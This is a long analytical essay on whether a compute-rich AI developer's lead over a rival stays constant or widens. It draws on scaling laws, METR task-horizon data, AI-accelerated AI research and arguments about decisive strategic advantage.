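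The figure depends heavily on what one counts. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of annual price falls of about 3-fold and 25-fold for particular mathematics tests. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that posted prices across the market, adjusted for model quality, only halved in a year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the amount of text generated faster than the price of text fell. These results are compatible with a 13-fold fall, which tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score and not what buyers typically pay. But they suggest that this measure overstates how fast useful work is getting cheaper. Zhu's index changes a great deal when it leaves out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data.

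Gundlach and colleagues include falling costs in a second model, in which a user runs AI systems but does not train them and pays a fixed price per piece of text. On a conservative estimate, running costs fall 9-fold a year, so the user can afford a model 9 times larger each year. Training a model 9 times larger takes about 9² = 81 times the compute if it is trained well, because it also needs more data. Training compute at the frontier grows only 14-fold a year, so the user can soon run the best model in existence, and the gap falls to zero.

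The data fit this model better than the one about training. Among commercial models, the gap in MMLU-Pro scores between the best model overall and the best one priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens has narrowed markedly, though some narrowing was expected because the test has a maximum score. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier, but this time lag doesn't measure the size of the capability gap.

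To benefit from models that take little compute to run, Follower also needs access to a trained one. If Leader publishes its best model or sells access to it, Follower's shortage of training compute matters much less. If Leader keeps the model to itself, Follower has to train its own and can benefit only from the slower convergence in training.

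## The case for a widening gap: capabilities that multiply with compute

A test score cannot rise above 100%, but there is no obvious limit to the length of project an AI system might finish, or to the number of copies of it that might work at once. If more compute multiplies such a quantity instead of adding to it, Leader's advantage grows every year even though the compute ratio stays the same. Suppose that a capability H rises as a power of effective compute:

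H = h·C^γ

where h and γ are positive constants that both developers share. When Leader has C, Follower has C/R, and the gap is

h·C^γ − h·(C/R)^γ = (1 − R^(−γ)) × Leader's H

The part in brackets never changes, so the gap grows in proportion to Leader's capability. The algebra is the same as for the gap in loss, which was proportional to Leader's reducible loss. That gap shrank because loss falls with compute, whereas H rises.

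### Task horizons

The best-known measure that seems to follow a power of compute is the task horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a logistic curve to the model's chance of success against the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

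A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, which is usually several times less. It also doesn't show how much the model's success varies among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

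There is a simple reason to expect a power law. Fogelson and colleagues extend their argument about getting many pieces of text right in a row to a task of n steps. If each step fails independently with probability ε and any error is fatal, the chance of finishing is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this to 50% gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

Suppose a model's horizon is the number of steps in a row it can complete half the time. A model that fails on 1% of steps has a horizon of 69 steps, and halving its error rate to 0.5% doubles the horizon to 138. If the error rate falls with compute C as C^(−α), as the reducible loss does, the horizon rises as C^α. With α at 0.155, the exponent used for loss, Leader's horizon would always be 43% longer than Follower's.

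The data suggest a bigger advantage. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers used nearly the same recipe for every size. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and directly measured only those of the Llama models, less carefully than METR normally would. The time horizon rose roughly as compute to the power of 0.45, so ten times the compute made it 2.8 times as long. A single exponent for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, or 95% after a correction for models that had too little training data for their size.

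An exponent of 0.45 is about three times the exponent for loss, so the argument about steps explains the shape of the relation better than its steepness. The argument also ignores the ability to notice and repair mistakes, which might improve with scale too. But 0.45 fits the historical trend. With effective compute growing 14-fold a year, horizons would double every seven months, as METR observed between 2019 and 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that they have since doubled about every 3.6 months. At the same exponent, that pace would require effective compute to grow about 160-fold a year, far above even the 50-fold that Ho's guess implies. The exponent may have risen, which would mean that Leader's advantage has also grown.

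For Leader and Follower, a round exponent of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy. Say that Leader's horizon is one hour in year 0.

| Year | Leader's horizon (hours) | Follower's horizon (hours) | Ratio | Difference (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 100 | 32 | 3.2 | 68 |

The difference between the two horizons in hours grows tenfold every two years. Their ratio stays at 3.2 and Follower stays exactly a year behind, so the gap is constant on a logarithmic scale. Whether the gap really widens depends on whether hours are a sensible unit.

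There is a fair case that Leader can do long tasks that Follower can't. METR counts only coherent tasks that don't split easily into independent pieces; it would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Follower therefore can't replace Leader's ten-hour run with three runs of its own. Spending more compute on each attempt may not help much either, since Fogelson and colleagues cite an analysis that found sharply diminishing returns. If finishing a 100-hour project is worth more than finishing a one-hour task, the work that only Leader can do becomes more valuable every year.

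### How reliable are long horizons?

The gap in hours is largest for long tasks, where the measurements are worst. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) adopted in January take people eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, the newsletter Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The top of that interval is about 13 times the bottom, while a tenfold difference in compute is supposed to change the horizon by a factor of about three.

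METR has since added much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. According to Faisal, the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The trend for long tasks therefore depends less on extrapolation than it did in the spring.

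Many errors in the horizons would not matter here. An error that multiplies both developers' horizons by the same factor changes the difference in hours, but not the ratio between the horizons or the growth rate of the difference. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. A more serious bias is possible if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. The human times for those tasks would then be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

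A bigger worry is that the same proportional increase in time horizon may be harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The Llama and Qwen models date from 2024, when most horizons were probably well under an hour, so an exponent estimated from them may be too high for longer tasks.

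Whitfill, Snodin and Becker saw a slight levelling off in their data, which points the same way. A curve that allows for it fitted a little better than a power law. That curve has a ceiling, so the gap in hours would eventually shrink if the trend kept following it.

METR's tasks may not resemble real work. METR says they are much "cleaner" than most jobs, because they have clear instructions and a computer can check the answers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR horizons at 80% success with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal use of AI. The extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Designing evaluations takes judgement, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff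 found no AI-designed evaluation useful.

These results make the gap in hours look much smaller for ordinary work, and probably slower to widen. They don't show that the gap is constant, because any positive exponent makes it widen. With an exponent of 0.155, each tenfold increase in compute enlarges the gap by 43%, compared with 216% for an exponent of 0.5.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

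The gap can also widen when capability rises with the logarithm of compute. The leader's advantage is then k·log R, which grows if new inventions raise k by helping large training runs more than small ones.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* looks for inventions of this kind. The researchers trained small Transformers, with at most 29 million parameters, and removed recent improvements, such as newer ways of representing word order, one at a time. They measured how much more compute each weakened version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than two. All of them together reduced it by a factor of less than ten, and this factor was about the same at every model size.

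The exception was the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The paper extrapolates that the gain was 77-fold for the training runs of 2017 and 352-fold for those of 2023, at about 10^22 FLOP. Developers also learned to train on more data for a given model size, which helped more at large scale and added a further factor of 3.7. Measured in logarithms, these two changes account for 88% of the progress the paper could explain. The paper concludes that efficiency grew tens of thousands of times for the largest developers, while small developers' gains from algorithms were only slightly larger than their gains from better hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same research as efficiency growth of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier.

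To see what this does to a fixed ratio, suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−α₁) with an old method and as C^(−α₂) with a new one. Leader's and Follower's chips, measured by the amount of old-method compute they replace, then have a ratio of

effective ratio = R^(α₂/α₁)

If an invention raises the exponent α from 0.10 to 0.11, a chip ratio of 10 becomes an effective ratio of 10^1.1, or 12.6. If another raises α to 0.12, the effective ratio becomes 15.8, and the leader's lead in reliability, α·log R, will have grown from 0.10 nines to 0.12.

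Each invention widens the gap only once, so the gap keeps growing only if such inventions keep coming. The paper found two, from 2017 and 2022. It did not study anything after 2023, including reinforcement learning, which could well have similar effects. The evidence for the Transformer also involves extrapolating over more than five orders of magnitude, and the researchers acknowledge that tuning the LSTM better might narrow the difference. In the earlier study behind its estimate of 2.8x a year, Epoch AI allowed the exponents to change over time and found that this contributed negligibly to progress.

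Follower also gets the benefit later. If both developers know the same methods, Follower can repeat Leader's best run once it has as many chips as Leader has now. With physical compute growing 5x a year, that takes at most 17 months. Shared progress in methods shortens the wait to 11 months if Follower's efficiency grows by 2.5x a year, and to 14 months if it grows by only 1.5x. The wait should be close to 11 months, because Follower's 10^23 FLOP is about ten million times the compute at which the paper found slow progress, and only a tenth of Leader's.

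*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) classifies "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, as an invention that helps mainly in very large training runs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained its models under US chip controls, still used it for V3. That model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train and performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million hours on better chips. Other improvements contributed, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but a tenfold shortage of chips evidently doesn't prevent a company from using such methods.

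The shortage of compute may matter more for discovering methods that need scale. In the experiments of Sanderson and colleagues, these methods made the smaller models worse and made no net difference to the larger ones. A developer that can run only small trials might discard an idea that would have worked in a large run. Follower would then have to wait for Leader to publish the idea, or learn of it some other way.

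### Ten times as many AI workers

Even if Follower's best model is as good as Leader's, Leader can run more copies of it. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, makes this argument in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but thought that the comparison missed the point. If AI systems are like remote employees, the number a country can employ depends on its compute. With roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could field about ten times as many, in fields from drug discovery to logistics. (The shares that Heim gives, 77% and 12% of the world's total, imply a ratio closer to six.)

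Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A company with one production line can still make a flagship product, but it can't make many units or try out many other products. Similarly, a country with little compute can train a competitive model by concentrating its compute on one project, since training the best models takes only a fraction of the compute that the leading American companies have.

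That concentration widens the difference in output. Suppose Leader has 100 units of compute, Follower has 10, and developing a model of a given quality takes 5. If both develop one, Leader has 95 units left to run it and Follower has 5. Leader can then do 19 times as much work with its model as Follower can, although the models are identical and Leader started with only 10 times as much compute.

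The number of copies rises in proportion to compute, which is a power law with an exponent of one. If Leader can run 10,000 copies and Follower 1,000, the difference is 9,000; when both have ten times the compute, it is 90,000. This gap grows faster than the one in task horizon, and the arithmetic is much more certain, because twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of the same model.

If Leader's model is also better, its advantages in model capability and running compute multiply. In their study of AI systems that do AI research, Cunningham and colleagues model effective AI labour as the compute available for running a model times a power of the model's capability. The estimates they cite imply that a tenfold increase in training compute adds as much effective labour as a 9- to 90-fold increase in running compute. With a tenfold advantage in both, Leader would have roughly 90 to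 900 times as much effective labour as Follower. This range is weak evidence because it combines studies of different tasks and older models, but it suggests that Leader's advantage is much smaller when Follower's model is equally capable.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that output grows in proportion to the number of AI workers. This can hold in customer service, where ten times as many AI agents can answer ten times as many calls if there are enough callers. In drug development, ten times as many AI chemists can propose ten times as many drugs, but the clinical trials take just as long. Cunningham and colleagues discuss the same problem in AI research, where a shortage of human judgement or of compute for experiments could leave extra AI workers with little to do.

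How much this hurts Leader depends on whether the other inputs merely reduce the value of extra workers or put a hard limit on what they can add. If output rises as the number of workers to the power 0.3, ten times the workers produce only twice the output. The gap still widens, because each time both developers' workforces grow tenfold, their outputs double and so does the difference between them. But if a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, so that extra workers can't speed that part up, ten workers finish the project 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand 9.9 times. As both workforces grow, Leader's advantage on that project almost disappears.

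Experiments don't yet show much about which case is more common. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents work on a research problem in parallel, and reports runs of up to 72 hours with one, two, four or eight agents. The formula that the system's designers fitted to the results has diminishing returns to extra agents, but they chose a formula with that property, and their measure of performance has a maximum of 100. The results also don't cover a developer that uses extra agents to work on more problems instead of putting them all on one. Fogelson and colleagues treat that case as an open economic question and expect the answer to vary a great deal between fields.

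## The case for a widening gap when AI speeds up AI research

Unlike customer service or drug development, AI research produces better AI. Leader can use its extra chips to run more AI researchers and more of the experiments that test their ideas. Those researchers then improve the models that will do the next round of research. This loop, known as research feedback, could widen the gap even if capability rises only with the logarithm of effective compute. The chip ratio would stay at ten, but Leader's methods would improve faster than Follower's, so the ratio of effective compute would grow.

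*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a simple model of a leader and a follower in such a race. The paper is about whether rival governments could sustain an agreement to pause AI development, but its equations apply equally well to two sides that don't pause.

### Research compute and the pace of progress

Gan measures capability on an index, F. It is 0 when AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering and 1 when they surpass human scientists in every field. The pace of progress along the index is

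pace = φ(F) × (research compute)^ε

φ(F) is research productivity, which rises with capability because better models are more useful for research. The exponent ε determines how much extra compute speeds research up. Gan assumes that ε is 0.5, so a developer has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace. With a tenth of Leader's research compute, Follower's pace at the same capability is 10^(−0.5), or 0.32, of Leader's. Follower is about 3.2 times slower.

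This is enough to make the effective ratio grow, if neither side learns from the other. Suppose that better methods multiply Leader's efficiency by 2.8 a year, the older estimate for language models. Follower makes the same discoveries 3.2 times more slowly, so its efficiency is multiplied by 2.8^0.32, or about 1.4, a year. The effective ratio then roughly doubles every year, from 10 to 20 after one year and 41 after two.

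Research feedback adds to this, because Follower also does its research with worse models. In Gan's model, research productivity rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1, and compute grows fourfold a year, slower than the tenfold annual growth in effective compute assumed so far for Leader and Follower. Leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, and covers the second half of that range in the last three months. If Follower starts level with Leader but has a tenth of the research compute, it has only reached 0.15 by then. Its pace at that point is about a 23rd of Leader's, because fewer chips make it 3.2 times slower and worse models make it another seven times slower.

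The lag in months, however, has a fixed upper limit. Dividing both sides of the formula by φ(F) shows that capability depends only on the total research input a developer has accumulated, where the input at each moment is (research compute)^ε. Follower accumulates this input at 0.32 of Leader's rate, but its rate keeps growing, so the time it needs to reach Leader's present total can't exceed ln R / ln G years. This is the lag formula from the constant-gap view, with G now standing for the yearly growth of research compute. With R = 10 and G = 4, the limit is 20 months. The limit doesn't depend on φ or ε, so the feedback, however strong, makes Leader gain more during each month of the lag but can't push the lag past 20 months.

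The lag has a limit only if compute keeps growing. If both sides' compute stayed constant, Follower would take 3.2 times as long as Leader to reach every level, and its lag would grow without end.

### How diffusion can hold the gap constant

Real followers don't have to rediscover everything. Gan adds a second source of progress for the follower, diffusion, which is the spread of ideas and methods from the leader:

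Follower's pace = own research + δ × (Leader's F − Follower's F)

Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month, so it is fast when the gap is wide and slow when the gap is narrow. Let ν be Leader's pace, a the pace of Follower's own research, and G the gap. Each month the gap changes by

ν − a − δG

If the gap is small, Leader pulls away. As the gap grows, diffusion transfers more each month, until it exactly offsets Leader's advantage in research. Setting the change to zero gives the gap at which this happens, the resting gap:

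G* = (ν − a) / δ

In Gan's illustrative example, the leader's research starts at a pace of 0.0123 a month, the follower's own research starts at 0.0016, and δ is 0.106. The difference between the two paces is 0.0107 a month, so the resting gap is 0.0107 / 0.106, or about 0.10. At that gap, diffusion removes as much each month as the leader's faster research adds. A wider gap shrinks towards 0.10 and a narrower one grows towards it, covering half the remaining distance every six and a half months.

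Gan's follower is weaker than Follower. Its own research runs at 0.13 times the leader's pace, which would correspond to 1/58 of the leader's research compute if ε is 0.5. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, the value of a is 0.0039 and the resting gap is 0.08. That follower has almost six times as much compute as Gan's but is only slightly closer to the leader, because both followers get most of their progress from diffusion.

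This result assumes the leader's pace is constant, but research feedback makes it accelerate. In Gan's model, Leader is about four times as fast after 12 months as at the start, and 28 times as fast after 18. The resting gap rises with Leader's pace, and the actual gap grows towards it but stays below it. The table below applies Gan's constants to Leader and Follower, both starting at F = 0. The lag is the time since Leader was at Follower's level.

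| Month | Leader | Follower without diffusion | Lag (months) | Follower with diffusion | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 3.9 | 0.05 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 7.2 | 0.15 | 3.8 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 10.1 | 0.43 | 3.7 |

Diffusion brings Follower much closer, but between months 12 and 18 the capability gap still grows from 0.14 to 0.57, even as the lag falls slightly. Judged by lag alone, Follower seems to be holding its position, but by month 18 the leading model surpasses every human scientist and Follower's model is not yet halfway to that level. When progress speeds up for both sides, the lag gets shorter, but each month of lag represents a larger difference in capability.

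How well diffusion restrains the gap depends on δ, which nobody has measured. Gan derives δ from the AI Futures Project's judgements that the follower is about six months behind and would take about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. A follower that kept pace through its own research alone would catch up in about six months. Taking twice as long implies that most of its progress came from diffusion, which fades as the gap closes. In a simplified version of the calculation, diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress. That share would be 94% if the lead were four months and 58% if it were eight.

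Diffusion might also work differently. If Follower learned of each discovery after a fixed delay, the lag would stay about constant and the capability gap would widen whenever progress sped up. If AI systems sped up copying as well as research, δ would rise and the gap might stop growing. The result therefore depends as much on how ideas reach Chinese developers as on the exponent in the research formula.

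Compute still affects how long a given lead would last if the leader stopped. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much research compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch a leader that stops, compared with 12 months for the standard follower. Halving the diffusion rate raises the standard follower's catch-up time to 14.9 months, and cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

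### Evidence of acceleration at Anthropic

Gan's constants describe a scenario that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, but there is now some evidence about how strong the feedback is before that point. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The data covered training compute, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, and METR also interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

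METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI assistance makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This speedup came five months earlier than in their scenario *AI 2027*, whose schedule many readers had thought too fast.

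The doubling is far from certain. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when the data include other companies' models. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis of Anthropic's own capability index, gives estimates that depend heavily on which model starts the faster trend. Progress sped up by a factor of 1.9, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, if the trend starts with Opus 4.5, but by a factor of 4.3 if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6.

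Outsiders can't check the best evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the findings already meet Anthropic's own definition of "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report.

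In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. On the public index of capabilities, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up then, but it did so by a similar amount in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year or so later. If AI assistance were responsible, we would expect progress in the best models across the industry to have sped up twice, and it hasn't obviously done so.

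This is a serious alternative, and the drop to 1.4x when other companies' models are included is some evidence for it. If nostalgebraist is right, a company caught up by using a method that a rival had already used, which is closer to diffusion than to research feedback. But METR saw data that nostalgebraist did not, and its estimate of AI's share allows for other causes, which METR thinks were more important in late 2025 than now. Most likely, AI assistance is already speeding up research at Anthropic substantially, and a factor of 1.7 is a rough guess at how much.

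Whether the capability gap widens depends on whether the follower speeds up too. Suppose Leader and Follower both gain k capability points a year and Follower is one year behind, so the gap is k points. If both double their pace, the gap is still k points and the lag falls from 12 months to six. If only Leader doubles its pace, the gap grows to 2k after one year and 6k after five. METR studied one American company, so its results can't distinguish these cases.

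There are reasons to expect something in between. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them, so a follower's researchers work with weaker assistants. But they can use rivals' published models as well as their own. A six-month-old assistant still helps them, and they eventually benefit from each improvement.

### How well AI systems choose experiments

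Research feedback will be stronger if AI systems can decide what to try as well as write the code. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) test one part of this, which they call experimental taste. They gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended research problems, in areas such as curating training data and fine-tuning existing models. Each model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for all of them. Each attempt could use a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

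The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. They measured how much chip time a model needed to match a given result. A model that needs 20 hours of chip time to match what the expert achieved with 40 has a compute multiplier of 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Among the best models of their time, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

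A compute multiplier can be put directly into the research formula. If Leader has this model and Follower relies on human experts, whose multiplier is 1 by definition, Leader's advantage in experimental compute rises from 10 to 23. With ε at 0.5, Leader is then 4.8 times as fast as Follower at the same capability, compared with 3.2 times before. If Follower gets an equally good model a year later and the three-month doubling continues, Leader's multiplier will by then be 37 and its advantage in experimental compute 160. The advantage then stays at 160 as long as Follower remains a year behind, because both multipliers double at the same rate. A steady trend in taste therefore gives Leader a large one-time increase in its advantage, which keeps growing only if the trend accelerates or the lag lengthens.

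More compute for running the model also seems to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by 38% and the total cost by 53%. The interval for the change in the multiplier runs from a 14% loss to more than a doubling, so the result is weak evidence that Leader can turn spare chips into better research decisions.

These numbers probably overstate what happens in a frontier laboratory. The tasks came with a clear and quick way to score each attempt. When the researchers withheld it on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although with so few tasks that could be chance. The test also gave everyone the problem to solve, and choosing the problem is a large part of research. None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a component that did not already exist in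 the literature, and most of the better ones combined known methods. (None of the human submissions was more inventive by the same classification.)

The speed-up is also specific to one way of measuring progress. When only the quality of the final result counts, regardless of compute, the models' scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration in December 2025. Models are becoming much quicker at matching a good researcher's results, but their ability to surpass those results is improving more slowly. This is enough to save Leader a lot of compute, but it helps less if the next advance requires a new idea.

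Jaffe and Sherburn also tested three Chinese models, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, which they classed as behind the frontier at release and left out of the trend. A model's score on this test would in any case measure only the help available to a Chinese developer's researchers, not how fast the developer was progressing.

### Does compute for experiments limit the loop?

AI systems that do research can multiply very quickly, but testing their ideas takes chips. The AI Futures Project has modelled an extreme case in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce a thousandfold and each new worker is as good as the best human AI researchers. Because compute for experiments stays the same, progress speeds up only about 25-fold. On average over that range, each tenfold increase in researchers speeds up progress about threefold.

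A 25-fold speed-up would still be enormous, since it would compress two years of progress into a month, but the group cites the figure to argue that a large advantage in people can't make up for a shortage of chips. It supposes that China might eventually have two to four times as much research talent as the United States, and expects this to make little difference. OpenAI spends about six times as much on compute as on staff, which fits the argument. The 25-fold figure comes from a model, not from observation.

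A compute limit therefore affects the gap in two opposite ways. It slows the loop, so Leader accelerates less. It also makes Follower's chip deficit harder to overcome, because neither clever people nor extra AI workers can replace the missing experiments. This second effect corresponds to a higher ε in Gan's formula, which assumes a value of 0.5. With a tenfold compute deficit, Follower would progress a tenth as fast as Leader did at the same capability if ε were 1, and half as fast if ε were 0.3.

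The acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against the strictest version of the compute limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. A shortage of compute for experiments would weaken the second step. Davidson argues that if research is already twice as fast, mostly because of extra labour, then some economists were wrong to think a shortage of compute would block the effect almost entirely.

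But Davidson always thought the limit would more plausibly appear later, and a doubling doesn't rule that out. Going from one assistant per researcher to a hundred may require few extra experiments, while going from a hundred to ten thousand may achieve nothing unless the chips multiply too. If much of the progress comes from methods that need large training runs, it would also slow whenever compute stopped growing, however many AI researchers a company had. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Lorica says METR's conclusion covers only the next year.

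Better taste is one way around the limit on experiments, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress in methods would speed up by itself, without more chips, only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research effort by at least about 15%. They estimated that each point actually raised it by about 9%, but they left out taste. Jaffe and Sherburn find that the compute multiplier from taste has recently doubled every 4.6 points, which adds about 15% per point to the effective compute for experiments.

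With this addition, if AI did all the research, the loop would sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, and the results depend on the assumption that taste on a single chip improves at the same rate as taste in a frontier laboratory. AI companies spend much more on compute than on people, so the 30% limit on experiments is hard to meet while humans remain a large part of the budget.

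In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that, unless developers deliberately slowed down, a company would probably prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI at some point in 2027. If the loop sustains itself from then on, a fixed chip ratio no longer limits how far Leader can pull ahead in the months before Follower reaches the same point. The limit on the lag also stops being reassuring, because it depends on Follower getting more chips, and most of the progress could happen before many new ones arrived. Follower would then depend on diffusion, just when Leader had the strongest reasons to keep its methods secret.

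## The case that a small deficit can be decisive

A small gap could still matter enormously if Leader can use it to gain something that Follower can never win back. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme version of this a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, which is a technological or other lead large enough for "complete world domination". According to a 2020 online summary of the book, a lead of months might be enough, because an AI system that became superintelligent (far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) months before any other might have time to stop its rivals. But the reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because the winner might also have to withstand every later attack.

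A lead could also be decisive on a smaller scale, for example by settling a war over territory. In either case the argument needs four premises:

1. Some AI capability has a threshold beyond which the consequences are very large.
2. Leader crosses the threshold before Follower.
3. Leader can turn its advantage into lasting power before Follower catches up.
4. Follower cannot copy, steal, deter or defend in that time.

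If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 24% chance, which is high enough to worry about if control of the world is at stake.

Much of the argument is about timing. Let u be the months Leader needs to put the capability to use, w the further months it needs to turn that use into lasting power, and T the months until Follower has an effective answer. The advantage is decisive only if

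u + w < T

Follower could answer with its own version of the capability, a stolen copy, a defence or a credible threat. Follower develops the capability itself 12 months after Leader, but T could be much shorter. If Follower can already deter Leader, T is zero.

### Thresholds and contests of rank

A threshold in ability is a point at which an AI system goes from useless to useful at some task. How often abilities appear suddenly is an empirical question, but the argument doesn't depend on the answer, because consequences can have thresholds too. Suppose Leader's AI gets steadily better at finding submarines. A rival with ten nuclear-armed submarines can still retaliate if the AI can locate nine of them, but may be helpless once a slight improvement lets the AI locate all ten.

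In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) list several capabilities of this kind, which they call superweapons. Some would give a country "subnuclear dominance", meaning that it could subdue its enemies but not stop a nuclear attack. An example is a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Others would give it a "strategic monopoly" by also neutralising its rivals' nuclear weapons. These include sensors that reveal submarines underwater and a missile defence that stops any retaliation. Hendrycks et al. also expect superintelligence to speed up all later military innovation, so a country that alone had it might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

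In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND's Jim Mitre (2025) asked the US Senate what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. Such a model might find and exploit weaknesses so well that its owner could disable an enemy's ability to strike back in cyberspace. Mitre calls this a "wonder weapon" and presents it as a possibility, without estimating how likely it is.

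In a contest of rank, the prize goes to whoever is best rather than to everyone who passes a fixed threshold, as when a government awards a contract to the model with the highest score. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the developer with more compute can keep winning such contests even as the underlying gap shrinks towards zero.

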